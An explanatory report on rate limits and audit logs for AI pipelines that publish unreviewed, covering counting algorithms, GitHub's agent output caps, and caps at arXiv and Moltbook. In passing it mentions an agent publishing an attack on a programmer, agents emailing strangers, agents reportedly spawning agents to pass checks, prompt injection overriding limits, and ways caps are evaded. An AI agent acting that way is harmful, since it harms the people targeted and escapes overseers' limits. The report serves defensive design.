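# Rate limits and audit logs for AI systems that publish without human review

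## How unattended publishing works and where it can be constrained

Some AI systems write and publish articles, posts, comments and emails without a person reading each item first. The chain of software that chooses a subject, generates the content and posts it is a *publishing pipeline*, and a pipeline that runs without this review is *unattended*. The *operator* is the person or organisation that sets up and runs the pipeline. The *platform* is the site or service where the content appears.

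Two controls, both much older than language models, apply to such systems. A *rate limit* caps how many items a system may publish in a given period. An *audit log* records actions so that others can later establish what happened and who was responsible. Neither requires anyone to judge whether an item is true or harmful, so both are cheap to run, but a system can comply with both and still publish false or harmful items.

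### One item, from timer to reader

A small experiment shows how unattended publishing works from start to finish. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen AI agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like network for AI agents, and published the instructions the agents followed in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*. An *agent* is an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. The *harness* is the program around the model that runs its tool calls and usually records them. The harness here was OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents.

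A timer started each run about every 20 minutes, when the harness sent the agent a one-line prompt to check the network and take part. According to OpenClaw's *Automations*, the scheduler can also start a run when another web service calls it or when a message arrives in a Gmail inbox.

The agent then checked for replies to its own posts, fetched the 25 newest posts on the network and picked three. The model wrote a comment on each, and sometimes a new post.

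Many pipelines run automatic checks at this point. Some of the Moltbook agents had instructions to test each action for accuracy and safety before taking it, so the model was checking its own work. Commercial tools offer fixed rules. The *Automations* guide from Frase, an article-writing service, gives the example of a rule that blocks any page without a meta description (the short summary that search engines often display). Rules like this can detect a missing part of a page but not a false sentence.

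Publishing takes one tool call, in which the model outputs a structured request and the harness sends it to the platform. Moltbook constrained this step by answering requests with a garbled arithmetic problem and keeping the item hidden unless the agent solved the problem within five minutes.

After that the platform distributes the item. On Moltbook, items went to other agents' feeds. On the open web, search engines do much of the distribution, and they don't seem to rank machine-written sites much lower than others. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, sent 10,000 how-to queries to Bing in 2025. For 43.8% of them, at least one of the top ten results led to a site whose prose came mostly from a language model. The median rank of such sites was 12, compared with 11 for the rest.

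Last, the agent saved the time of its visit to a file. The agent writes this file for its own use on the next run, so it shouldn't be treated as an audit log.

In the experiment, the timer kept starting sessions after the agents reached Moltbook's rate limits, but these sessions produced nothing publicly visible. Comments that failed the arithmetic test could also count as activity in the session logs without becoming public. The operators' record and the public record of the same week could therefore differ even though nobody had tampered with either.

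### Why operators stop reading

AI systems publish without human review mostly because reading is slow. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies and put the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. The average blog post ran to 1,333 words in 2025, according to a survey of 808 content marketers that MarketingProfs reported. At that speed, reading an average post once takes about 5.6 minutes (1,333 ÷ 238).

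| Items a day | Reading time a day | Full-time readers (8 hours each) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 minutes | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9 hours 20 minutes | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 93 hours 20 minutes | 11.7 |

These figures are minimums because they include no time for checking facts or fixing sentences. Some pipelines publish well above the volume in the bottom row. Jordaan (2026) reports in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* that more than 40 French media outlets took legal action against one AI news site that was copying some 6,000 articles a day. Reading that output would take 70 people working full time.

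Orbit Media's *Blogging Statistics 2026* reports that the marketers it covers were spending almost four hours on each post by 2019. A six-minute read-through added very little to that work. Once a model does the writing, the read-through is a large part of the remaining human labour, so it is the obvious thing to cut.

Vendors have built reduced human review into their products. A Frase customer who turns on auto-publishing starts with the setting "Require your approval". After five approvals, at an approval rate of 90% or more within 30 days, the software suggests "Publish without review", though the customer can switch sooner or not at all. The shortest route to that suggestion is five approvals out of five, since one rejection in six drafts would lower the rate to 83%. Five drafts are a small sample. If one draft in five deserved rejection, and the bad ones fell at random, a careful reviewer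 would still see five good ones in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The same product has rough versions of a rate limit and an audit log. The automation pauses when its monthly allowance runs out, and the run history has a button for rolling an article back. On the recommended setting, the product also stops automatically publishing a content type when approvals fall below 80% over the last 20 drafts. But the approval rate depends on someone approving and rejecting drafts. Once drafts skip review, a person still sees those held back by an automatic rule but may never open the others.

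Users also tend to let agents run unattended more often as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%, so they had replaced approving each step with watching and stepping in. It isn't clear that this carries over to publishing. A programmer can test code before releasing it, but an article reaches readers as soon as the tool call succeeds, and interrupting the agent after that doesn't help anyone who has already read it.

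In He and Govindan's web sample, 79.6% of the mostly machine-written sites had a clear financial incentive, such as advertising or a service for sale, compared with 59.9% of the others. Among older sites in the study's Bing results that had been publishing steadily before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, those that are now mostly machine-written had a median of 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after that date as before it. For the other sites, the ratio was 0.7. An owner who earns money from one-off visits gains from every extra page and probably loses little when one is wrong.

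### How much automated publishing there is

Nobody has a direct count of unattended publishing. Researchers can estimate how much text on the web a model wrote or edited, but that total includes both unattended publishing and any text that a person reviewed before it went up.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest estimate of how many web pages contain AI text, based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

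The Pew Research Center's estimate is much lower. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, and on more than a third of pages dating from after ChatGPT's release. Pew's focus on English can't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Both teams used the same detector, Open Pangram, so the difference presumably comes from how they sampled pages and from Visokay's team correcting for detector errors.

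The AI-generated share is higher among new articles, and it has stopped rising. The marketing firm Graphite classed 49.9% of new English-language articles as primarily AI-generated in the first quarter of 2026, almost the same as a year earlier, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reported this as a stall. The share of the whole web can still rise while the share of new articles stays flat, because old human-written pages make up less of the total each year. Most of the growth that Visokay's team measured also came from small, poorly connected sites, such as those of a dog-walking service or a roofing contractor, and many of their pages may not be articles. Part of the stall could also be an artefact of detectors missing text from newer models. Visokay and Govindan built test sites with several 2026 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and their classifier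 missed every site from those two. They therefore treat their main estimate, that 20.9% of the sites archived between January and July 2026 are mostly machine-written, as a lower bound.

AI content farms come closer to unattended publishing. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had identified 3,006 of them by March 2026 and was finding 300 to 500 more each month. Jordaan reports that the count had reached 3,749 by July. Each farm tends to publish dozens of articles a day. At two dozen each, the 3,749 farms would publish about 90,000 articles a day. NewsGuard's criteria are heavy use of AI, no clear disclosure of it and a presentation that suggests human authors, so a farm whose articles are reviewed by an editor could still qualify. The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach lists more than 15,000 sites in French alone, most of them run by fewer than 300 operators.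 A cap that applies to each site separately would do little to limit the total output of an operator who owns fifty sites.

Personal agents act for one user, with access to that user's accounts, and can post and send email. OpenClaw sets up a "Proactive check" that runs every 30 minutes by default, without a request from the user, and reports to the owner by direct message. Moltbook alone hosted over 200,000 verified agents and 15 million comments in spring 2026, according to Wilson and colleagues. The default instructions for an OpenClaw agent, which they reprint, include advice to be careful with emails, tweets and "anything public". A model may not follow advice in its prompt. Agents in the AI Village, a public experiment, have sent strangers unwanted emails, and an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a programmer. A rate limit in the harness or at the platform applies regardless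 of what the model writes, provided the agent can't change it.

### Who can hold a control

Three parties can limit or log a pipeline: the operator, the model provider, and the platform. Each sees a different part of its activity.

The operator can see the most. The prompts, drafts, tool calls and tool responses all pass through the harness, as does the configuration, which can change the output substantially. When Wilson and colleagues changed a single text file describing an agent's personality, the average length of a post or comment went from 9 words to 261. No outsider would know that such a file existed. The operator also knows whether anybody reads the drafts, but may not know what became public. To measure that, the researchers had to collect their own agents' posts back from Moltbook. A larger problem is that the operator is usually the one who has a reason to publish more and who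 decides whether to keep a log at all.

The model provider sees requests from thousands of customers, but only fragments of what each customer is doing. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made through its public interface and could not reliably group them into sessions. It could not tell whether the financial trades in the data were real or simulated, or whether a customer's staff later reviewed the output. Its estimate that 73% of the calls had a person involved in some way is therefore uncertain, and the company says it is probably too high. A provider can cap requests, but this doesn't directly limit how much is published, because one article may take thirty calls and a script may post the text from one call to thirty sites. If an operator runs an openly available model on its own machines, no provider can see or cap its requests.

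The platform has access to the finished items, the accounts they come from and their timing, and it can compare one operator's accounts with everyone else's. It doesn't have access to the prompt or the abandoned drafts, and it can't tell whether a person read the items before publication. It is the natural place to limit what the public receives, provided it is independent of the operator. With content farms it often isn't, because the operator owns the site. The nearest outside parties are then the search engine that sends visitors and the advertising network that pays for them, and the advertising network may have more information. He and Govindan traced 18 sites with a total of over 290,000 posts to one account on AdSense, Google's advertising service. Each site credited its articles to a single invented author, and a visitor would have taken the sites for 18 separate publications, although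 Google was paying one account.

### What a limit and a log promise

A rate limit caps how many items a system can publish in a given period. If a pipeline may publish ten items a day and a fault goes unnoticed for three days, at most thirty faulty items get out. An audit log lets someone find those items afterwards, see which prompt and model version produced them, and work out who had switched off review. The limit has to be in force before the fault occurs, and the log has to be running during it. Neither control assesses content, so a pipeline capped at ten items a day can still publish ten false articles a day and log each one in full.

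Three other controls deal with the content or its origin. A content filter scans an item's text and blocks the item if the text matches something forbidden. An approval gate holds every item until a person accepts it, as in Inkeep's *Review, approve, and publish*, where an agent drafts documentation and the customer's team decides whether it goes live. An AI label discloses that a machine wrote the text and leaves readers to decide how far to trust it.

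## How a limit on output is built

Whoever builds a limit such as "ten posts a day" has to decide when the day starts, whether all ten posts may appear in the same minute, whether an edit counts as a post, and what happens to the eleventh post. Some of these choices let through far more than ten posts.

### Four ways to count

Suppose a pipeline is limited to publishing ten blog posts a day, and a fault makes it submit posts as fast as it can.

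A *fixed window* is the simplest limit. The software divides time into equal periods, here calendar days, and counts the publications in the current one. Once the count reaches ten, the software blocks further publications until midnight, when the count resets to zero.

The faulty pipeline can publish ten posts just before midnight and ten more just after without either day's counter passing ten. A fixed window with a limit of L items can admit 2L items in a short span across a boundary. The documentation for PyCurb, a Python library, gives an example in which a client limited to 100 requests a minute sends 200 in about two milliseconds. Fixed windows are still common because they are simple and need few resources to run, according to Apache APISIX's *API Gateway Rate Limiting*, a guide to software that filters requests to web services.

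A *sliding window* always covers the previous 24 hours, so it has no fixed boundary between counting periods. The software stores the time of every publication. When a new item arrives, the software deletes times more than 24 hours old and publishes the item only if fewer than ten remain. This prevents more than ten posts in any 24-hour span, but all ten can still appear in one minute.

Storing the time of every post takes little space for one blog but a lot for a platform with millions of accounts. A version that uses less storage keeps only two counts, today's and yesterday's. It multiplies yesterday's count by the fraction of yesterday that falls within the last 24 hours, then adds today's. If the pipeline published eight posts yesterday and four so far today, the estimate at 06:00 is 4 + 8 × 18/24 = 10, and the software refuses the next post. The estimate assumes that yesterday's posts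 were evenly spread. If all eight went out late in the evening, the true count is 12.

A *token bucket* controls bursts and the long-run average separately. The bucket holds at most b tokens, and the software refills it at a steady rate r. Each publication uses one token, and the software refuses an item when less than one token is left. If b is 3 and r is 10 a day for the blog, the software adds one token every 2 hours 24 minutes until the bucket is full.

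```
capacity = 3                # b, the largest burst
rate     = 10 / 86400       # r, in tokens per second

tokens, last = load_state() # on first use: capacity, now()

function try_publish(item):
    t      = now()
    tokens = min(capacity, tokens + rate * (t - last))
    last   = t
    allowed = (tokens >= 1)
    if allowed:
        tokens = tokens - 1
    save_state(tokens, last)
    if allowed:
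        publish(item)
    return allowed
```

The code needs no timer because it calculates how many tokens have arrived since the last request. If the bucket is full at 09:00 and five posts arrive together, the first three go out at once. If the pipeline keeps retrying the other two, the fourth goes out at 11:24 and the fifth at 13:48.

A token bucket lets the pipeline publish at most b + r × t items in any span of length t, because the pipeline can use at most b tokens from the start of the span and at most r × t that arrive during it. With the blog's settings, the limit is 3 posts in any minute and 13 in any 24 hours (3 + 10 × 1), which may surprise an operator who set the rate to "ten a day". To guarantee no more than ten in any 24 hours, b and r have to add up to ten, for example a burst of 3 and a refill of 7 a day. The long-run average then falls to seven a day.

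The limit also depends on saving the token count between restarts. If the program keeps the count only in memory and starts with a full bucket each time, a pipeline that crashes and restarts twenty times in an hour can publish 60 posts.

A *leaky bucket* evens out the flow completely. Arriving items join a queue of limited length, and the software releases them one at a time at a fixed interval. If the queue is full, it discards new arrivals. At ten a day, the blog gets one post every 2 hours 24 minutes however many arrive together. (Some writers use the same name for a counter that drains at a steady rate. That version has no queue and behaves like a token bucket.)

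The table gives the most posts that the faulty pipeline could publish under each limit.

| Limit | Setting | Any minute | Any 24 hours | Any 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 10 per calendar day | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Sliding window (exact) | 10 per 24 hours | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Token bucket | burst of 3, refill of 10 a day | 3 | 13 | 73 |
| Leaky bucket | 1 every 2 h 24 min | 1 | 11 | 71 |

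The four methods allow nearly the same output over a week but differ by a factor of twenty over a minute, so the choice matters most where someone would notice a fault quickly. An operator can also combine them, for example by requiring each post to pass both a token bucket and a sliding window of ten posts a day.

### What to count

GitHub, a site where many programmers store and discuss their code, documents its limits on AI agents in unusual detail. Its Agentic Workflows feature, now in public preview, runs an agent on a project when a timer or event triggers it. In GitHub's introductory example, the agent reviews the project's activity once a day and posts a summary that nobody has to read first. The summary appears as an *issue*, a discussion thread attached to the project.

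GitHub counts each kind of output separately. The defaults in GitHub's *Safe Outputs* allow one new issue, one comment and ten review comments on code in each run. There is no cap on the total, so each kind of output an operator enables increases the number of outputs a run can publish.

The number of actions can also be a poor measure of their effect. By default, an agent can make five calls to add labels, each with up to ten labels, so a limit of five calls permits 50 labels. One comment can contain 50 links. A single email can go to 500 people, so a limit on email should count recipients.

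Edits need their own limit, because an agent limited to ten new posts can still rewrite all ten any number of times. GitHub caps updates to issues at one per run by default. It also has an option that adds a day's later reports to the first one as comments, which don't count toward the limit on new issues. This option reduces clutter in the issue list but doesn't reduce the amount of text published.

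For some harms, the best unit to limit may be posts that name the same person. An ordinary counter gives the same total for ten posts about one private individual as for ten posts about ten subjects. A cap of one post per named person per week would prevent a pile-on, although it wouldn't have prevented MJ Rathbun's attack on a programmer, which needed only one post. The software would also have to recognise names and tell apart people who share one, which would make the limit somewhat more like a content filter.

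### Whose allowance it is

Each counter applies to a particular person or thing, and programmers call the identifier that selects the counter its *key*. *Rate Limiting Patterns*, antirez's guide for the database Redis, gives an example in which the key is "ratelimit:user123:" followed by the start time of the window. All requests that produce the same key share one allowance.

If a limit applies per agent, an operator can get a larger allowance by running more agents. A cap of ten posts a day per agent would have allowed the team behind the thirteen Moltbook agents 130 posts a day. A limit per credential (the secret code a program uses to log in) or per account has the same weakness wherever a second one is easy to get. A limit per owner is the hardest to get around this way, but somebody has to establish who the owner is. Moltbook allows one agent per person and checks this through ownership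 of an X account. Wilson and colleagues mention online reports that agents have created other agents that can pass the check.

GitHub lets an operator limit how often each user can trigger a workflow, but by default it exempts anyone with write access to the project (*Rate Limiting Controls*). The limit is sensible protection against outsiders who keep triggering the agent, but it does nothing about a mistake by the project's own team unless the team removes the exemption.

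A limit can also stop working because its key no longer applies. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) explains that when an organisation pays directly for its workflows' model use, budgets set for individual users have no effect, because the system doesn't attribute the cost to any user. An organisation that switches to paying directly and wants to keep a cap has to set a new one under a different key.

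### Over what period

A limit over a short period controls bursts but can still allow a high total, which takes a limit over a longer period to control. GitHub's limit on triggering can be set to between one and ten runs per user in a window of up to three hours, and the default window is one hour. Five runs an hour adds up to 120 a day, and even the strictest setting, one run every three hours, allows eight.

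GitHub's caps on issues and comments apply to each run, not to a period of time. The most a workflow can post in a day is the cap multiplied by the number of runs, so the trigger limits output as much as the cap does. With a cap of one, a workflow on a daily timer creates at most one issue a day. With the same cap, a workflow that comments on every new issue will post 500 comments on a day when strangers open 500 issues. GitHub's *Cost Management* rates timers as a low and predictable risk and triggers such as code uploads as a high one, since a busy project can set them off many times a day. The guide is about bills, but the same reasoning applies to publications.

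Agents can multiply quickly if runs can start other runs. If every agent starts three more, the fifth generation has 243 agents (3⁵). GitHub's default lets a run assign work to only one other agent, which keeps each generation at one. An issue or comment that a workflow posts with its standard credentials also doesn't trigger further workflows, so two agents can't keep triggering each other by replying. GitHub adds a ten-second pause between assignments, which operators can't switch off. The pause spreads out the load, but on its own it would still permit 8,640 assignments a day.

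### What happens to the excess

If an agent requests more items than the limit allows, GitHub rejects the whole batch. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), if an agent requests four issues when the limit is three, the system creates none. GitHub does this because carrying out part of a batch could leave the project in an inconsistent state. The error message lists the titles of the rejected issues and explains how to raise the limit.

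A blog's limit can block every post in a run that exceeds a cap of, say, ten. A faulty run that tries to publish 200 posts then publishes nothing, which is better than letting the first ten through. But a run with eleven sound articles also publishes nothing, and a faulty run that stays within the cap publishes everything.

The agent may not know that a request was rejected. In GitHub's design, the agent receives a success message when the system records its request, before the system counts the requests. An agent that reports "I posted four issues" could be relying on those success messages.

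A queue loses no posts, but it only postpones the excess. Suppose the blog's pipeline writes 30 posts a day and the limit releases ten. If the fault lasts five days, the pipeline writes 150 posts, publishes 50 and leaves 100 waiting. Those 100 take another ten days to appear, so readers eventually get all 150.

The delay is useful only if someone checks the queue and deletes the bad items. Otherwise it can make things worse. An operator who fixes the prompt on the fifth day but forgets the queue will keep publishing faulty posts until the fifteenth. A maximum queue length helps, as does an expiry time after which the software discards unpublished items. Expiry also suits news, since a ten-day-old report is rarely worth posting.

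Sending the excess posts to a person restores some review. At an average of 5.6 minutes per post, reading the 20 surplus posts takes almost two hours a day. The first ten still go out unread, and there's no reason to expect them to be better than the rest. The reviewer may still catch a fault that affects the whole batch if they have the authority to stop the pipeline and don't just approve or reject each post.

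### Why the prompt is the wrong place for a limit

The easiest way to limit an agent is to write the limit into its instructions, but this is unreliable. In the Moltbook experiment, an agent called Oracle had an instruction in its personality file to write one post or comment per long session, and the checklist shared by all thirteen agents included an instruction to write three comments in every session. Oracle couldn't fully obey both. The researchers measured the length, style and topics of what the agents wrote, so their results don't show which instruction Oracle followed.

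An agent also needs to know how much it has already published. Two of the Moltbook agents had instructions to keep no memory of earlier sessions. Such an agent can't keep to a daily limit unless it looks up its own posts each time. Even an agent with a good memory is vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. If the limit is only text in the prompt, the agent gives the attacker's instructions roughly the same weight.

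In GitHub's design, the agent runs with a read-only credential, so it cannot publish directly. Instead, it submits structured requests, which the software adds to a file. After the agent has finished, a separate job with write permission reads the file. The job checks the format of each request, counts the requests of each kind against the cap, and cleans the text before creating the issue or comment. A hijacked agent can fill the file with requests, but it cannot post them itself.

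The caps are set in a settings block, separate from the prompt. Edits to the prompt take effect on the next run, but operators have to recompile the workflow after changing a cap. The software computes a fingerprint of the settings during compilation and checks it before each run to detect later changes, such as raising a cap from "1" to "unlimited". Someone who controls the project's source files can still change the cap and recompile, and GitHub recommends that a second person review such changes.

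These limits work only if the agent has no other way to publish. GitHub warns in its FAQ that operators can give an agent direct write permission or add custom jobs, and that the caps don't constrain either. Similarly, a harness that limits a blog to ten posts a day would not constrain an agent that can read the blog's password from a file.

### Parallel runs and retries

Even a counter in the right place can let through too many posts if several runs check it at once. Suppose the blog has a limit of ten posts a day, has published nine, and two runs finish at the same moment. Each reads "9" from the counter, publishes a post because the total is below the limit, and writes "10". The blog now has eleven posts, but the counter shows ten. With n runs in parallel, the total can reach 9 + n.

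The remedy is an *atomic reservation*. The software checks for a free place and claims it in a single step, so no other run can act in between. The Redis guide shows how to do this with one command that adds one to the counter and returns the new total. One of the two runs gets 10 and publishes, while the other gets 11 and stops. The token bucket code above needs the same protection, because two runs could load the same saved state and use the same token.

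A run should reserve a place under the limit before it publishes. If the platform clearly rejects the item, the software can release the place. If the outcome is unclear, it's safer to count the place as used, since the worst result is one post fewer than the limit allows.

GitHub applies its caps to each run independently, with no locking between runs, for simplicity, according to its specification. A separate control queues agent jobs that use the same AI engine. This prevents a backlog of simultaneous jobs but doesn't add their outputs together, so ten consecutive runs with a cap of one issue each can still create ten issues.

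Retries can also make a post appear twice. If the connection fails after the platform publishes the post but before the confirmation arrives, the harness has no way to determine whether the post reached the platform and may send it again.

Repeating an *idempotent* operation, such as adding a label, changes nothing further. GitHub's specification lists creating an issue and adding a comment as operations that aren't idempotent; repeating either one produces a second copy. When GitHub's interface rejects a request because of too much traffic, the job waits 60 seconds before trying again, then 120, then 240, and then gives up. Those retries are safe because the rejected request published nothing. Retrying a request whose outcome is unknown is dangerous because it may publish a second copy.

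An *idempotency key* prevents a retry from publishing the same item twice, if the platform supports it. The sender attaches a unique label to the request and reuses it on every retry. The platform stores the labels it has handled, and when one comes back, it returns the earlier result instead of publishing again. The limiter should also check the label, so that a retry doesn't count twice against the limit.

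A conventional program that repeats a job usually produces the same text, so a fingerprint of the text can serve as the job's key. A language model that writes the same article twice will probably word it differently, and the fingerprints won't match. The key should instead identify the job itself, as "story 4812" does. GitHub offers a rougher safeguard that discards a new issue whose title matches or nearly matches that of an open or recently closed one. This catches exact repeats but would miss a second version with a new headline.

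### Limits on model calls and spending

Many operators already have a different kind of limit, on how often they call a model or how much they spend. For example, GitHub's *AI Credits Specification* (2026) sets a default cap of 1,000 credits ($10) on a single run and, for most automatic triggers, 5,000 credits ($50) on a workflow in any 24 hours.

A spending cap is a weak limit on publication because the cost of a post varies widely. If a short post costs five cents to write, $50 pays for 1,000 of them. If the operator switches to a model at a tenth of the price, the same cap allows 10,000. The cap gets looser as models get cheaper, without anyone changing it. A cap can also be too tight, since an agent that spends $10 on research for one careful article may have to stop before publishing anything.

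Spending caps catch a fault that publication limits miss: an agent that works continuously and publishes nothing. The Moltbook experiment shows how this can happen. Its timer kept starting sessions after agents had reached the platform's limits, although the researchers had chosen the schedule to stay within them. An agent that starts a session every 20 minutes has 72 sessions a day, and at three comments per session it would attempt 216 comments. The researchers sometimes had to restart sessions by hand, occasionally at a different frequency. They estimated about 400 sessions per agent over the week but found it hard to say exactly how many had been effective.

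The platform's limit kept the excess comments from becoming public. But it had no connection to the timer, so each new session could keep using the model to write comments that Moltbook would refuse. The harness can avoid this by checking the remaining allowance before it calls the model. GitHub's limit on triggering works similarly. A short preliminary job counts the user's recent runs and, if the user has reached the limit, cancels the new one before the agent starts.

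## What happened when platforms capped output

Several large platforms limit how much each user may post, and the newest limits are a response to AI. Evidence of their effects is weak. Most available figures compare totals from before and after a change. None of the five platforms in the table seems to have published a controlled comparison between users who face the cap and similar users who don't.

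| Platform | Cap | In force from | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2 submissions a month per submitter | October 2026 | Total submissions, before and after |
| Moltbook | 1 post per 30 minutes per agent | Early 2026 | Counts of floods and duplicates, with no "before" |
| English Wikipedia | About 1 edit per 10 seconds for an approved bot | Long before language models | Nothing that isolates the rate |
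| Amazon | 3 new self-published books a day | September 2023 | No counts |
| WhatsApp | Forwarding to 5 chats at a time, later 1 for much-forwarded messages | 2019 and 2020 | The company's before-and-after figures; independent simulations |

### arXiv's two papers a month

arXiv is the largest archive of *preprints*, research papers that authors share before a journal has reviewed them. It isn't an unattended publisher. Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, describes about 300 volunteer moderators who check that submissions meet minimum standards. The cap exists to protect their time.

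Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has allowed each submitter to send at most two papers per calendar month, in any field. Boboris (2026) explained arXiv's reasons in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Before AI, the work of writing a paper limited how many one person could send, and moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded that level. AI tools have put that limit in doubt. Boboris called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

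Submissions roughly doubled over eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then roughly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Divided equally among 300 moderators, the papers came to about 135 each.

The cap counts rejected papers, because moderators spend time on those too, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. It doesn't count papers that the submitter deletes before arXiv announces them. The cap resets each calendar month, so on its own it would let someone submit two papers on October 31 and two more on November 1. But a 2024 rule allows each submitter no more than three papers under consideration at once, so the fourth would have to wait until arXiv had dealt with one of the others. A separate rule limits new versions of an existing paper to one per week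 once it has reached its fifth version.

In October, the cap's first month, submissions went up. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152, which is 1,789 more than in September, or 4.4%. October is a day longer, and the daily average rose by only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. (Both months had 22 weekdays, so the average per weekday rose by the full 4.4%.)

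One month's total can't show that the cap failed, because that depends on how many papers would have arrived in October without a cap, and the earlier figures support very different guesses. *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, a report by the Polish radio station RMF24, gives 26,646 submissions for September 2025, so September 2026 was 51% higher. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* gives a rise of only 30% for January to September as a whole, to 270,685. These figures imply an average of about 28,800 a month for the first eight months of 2026, and September was 40% above that.

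Without the cap, October might have brought far more than 42,152 papers if September was the start of much faster growth, or fewer if September was a spike, in which case the cap would have achieved little. The season matters too, since arXiv has set monthly records in October in earlier years.

arXiv had also changed several other rules within about a year. Gault (2026) lists them in a report for the news site 404 Media. In late 2025, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science. In January 2026, it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one. In May, it announced one-year bans for researchers who submit AI slop. Some effects of these changes may have arrived in the same months as the cap's.

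The total is also a poor measure of whether the cap achieves its purpose. A cap of two papers directly affects only people who would have sent three or more. Suppose 1,000 people would have sent five papers each in October. The cap removes 3,000 papers, but if 4,800 newcomers send one each, the total still rises by 1,800.

Newcomers may account for most of the growth. According to a researcher's analysis reported by Data & Society, a research institute, the surge in arXiv submissions in September 2025, a record month, came primarily from new submitters. A cap of two papers does not stop a newcomer from submitting one, but it could reduce the number each newcomer submits later.

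Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, offered a seemingly different diagnosis in a statement that Gault quotes. He blamed "a relatively small proportion of authors" for submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Both accounts can be true, since one is about the number of papers and the other is about the time spent on them. If so, the cap could relieve moderators without lowering the total number of papers. To test this, arXiv would need to compare support tickets, delays and papers per submitter before and after October 1.

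### Submitter or author

The arXiv cap applies to the person who submits a paper, not to every author named on it. Some accounts describe a limit on each author, which would mean that a scientist named on three papers in a month had broken it. The Insider's report begins that way but then explains that a paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploaded it. Avasthi (2026), a scientist who opposes the cap, reads it the same way and notes that arXiv tells co-authors in its guidance to coordinate who submits. A scientist can therefore appear on ten new papers in a month by uploading two and having four co-authors upload two each.

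The day after the cap began, the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get around it by rotating submitters. The cap is a small inconvenience for them. Avasthi points out that a *paper mill*, a business that produces research papers in bulk for sale, can do so just as easily.

Every cap that applies per account has the same weakness. Publishing N items under a cap of L items per account takes N/L accounts, so if each account costs c, evading the cap costs about c × N/L. A mill with 100 papers a month needs 50 arXiv submitters, and halving the cap would double that number. But even a very strict cap costs almost nothing to evade if c is close to zero.

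On arXiv, much of c comes from the endorsement rule. Before January, a new author needed only an academic email address to qualify. Now an existing author has to vouch for them. The cap depends on this rule, because a mill could otherwise multiply its submitters cheaply. The rule also depends on the cap, since a single endorsed submitter could otherwise send any number of papers until a moderator stepped in. But the mill's customers may already have endorsements, in which case the mill pays nothing extra.

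### Moltbook and the free account

Accounts on Moltbook cost almost nothing when the site opened in late January 2026. Reports from its first weeks conflict over whether it had any limits, largely because some describe posting, which Moltbook limited, and others describe registration, which it didn't.

Moltbook's instruction file for agents limited them to one post every 30 minutes. Early versions of the file allowed 50 comments an hour. A February version allowed one comment every 20 seconds, up to 50 a day, with stricter limits during an agent's first 24 hours. Registration had no rate limit, and Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz had a single agent register 500,000 accounts.

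Moltbook soon had about 1.6 million registered agents. Wiz found the site's database open to outsiders and counted about 17,000 human owners in it, an average of more than 90 agents each. A limit of one post every 30 minutes allows each agent 48 posts a day. Under that limit, 1.6 million agents could publish about 77 million posts a day, compared with 816,000 if each of the 17,000 owners had only one agent.

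Actual output was far below that because few of the registered agents were active. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports 6,159 active agents, 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments in the first three and a half days. Wilson and colleagues' figure of over 200,000 agents for the spring covers only verified agents, so it doesn't contradict the much larger number of registrations.

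The posting limit also seems to have failed at times in the first days. *"Humans welcome to observe"* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 44,411 posts from before February and found that a small number of agents could flood the site with posts less than a minute apart. A working limit of one post per agent every 30 minutes would have stopped them, so either Moltbook wasn't yet enforcing the limit or the agents had found a way past it.

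In Holtz's data, 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates of widely repeated templates. A rate limit doesn't prevent this duplication, because an agent allowed 50 comments a day can post the same sentence 50 times.

None of these studies measures the effect of Moltbook's limits. The site had posting rules almost from the start, so there is no earlier period to compare, and its population was changing quickly. The studies do show that many duplicates and bursts of spam can occur on a site with published limits.

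### Where another account is expensive

English Wikipedia makes it much harder to add a second bot. An operator has to describe the bot's task in public to the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers. The group usually orders a short trial and examines the edits before it decides. The bot then works from its own account, which names the operator. A second bot started to double the output also needs approval, and administrators can block it if it runs unapproved.

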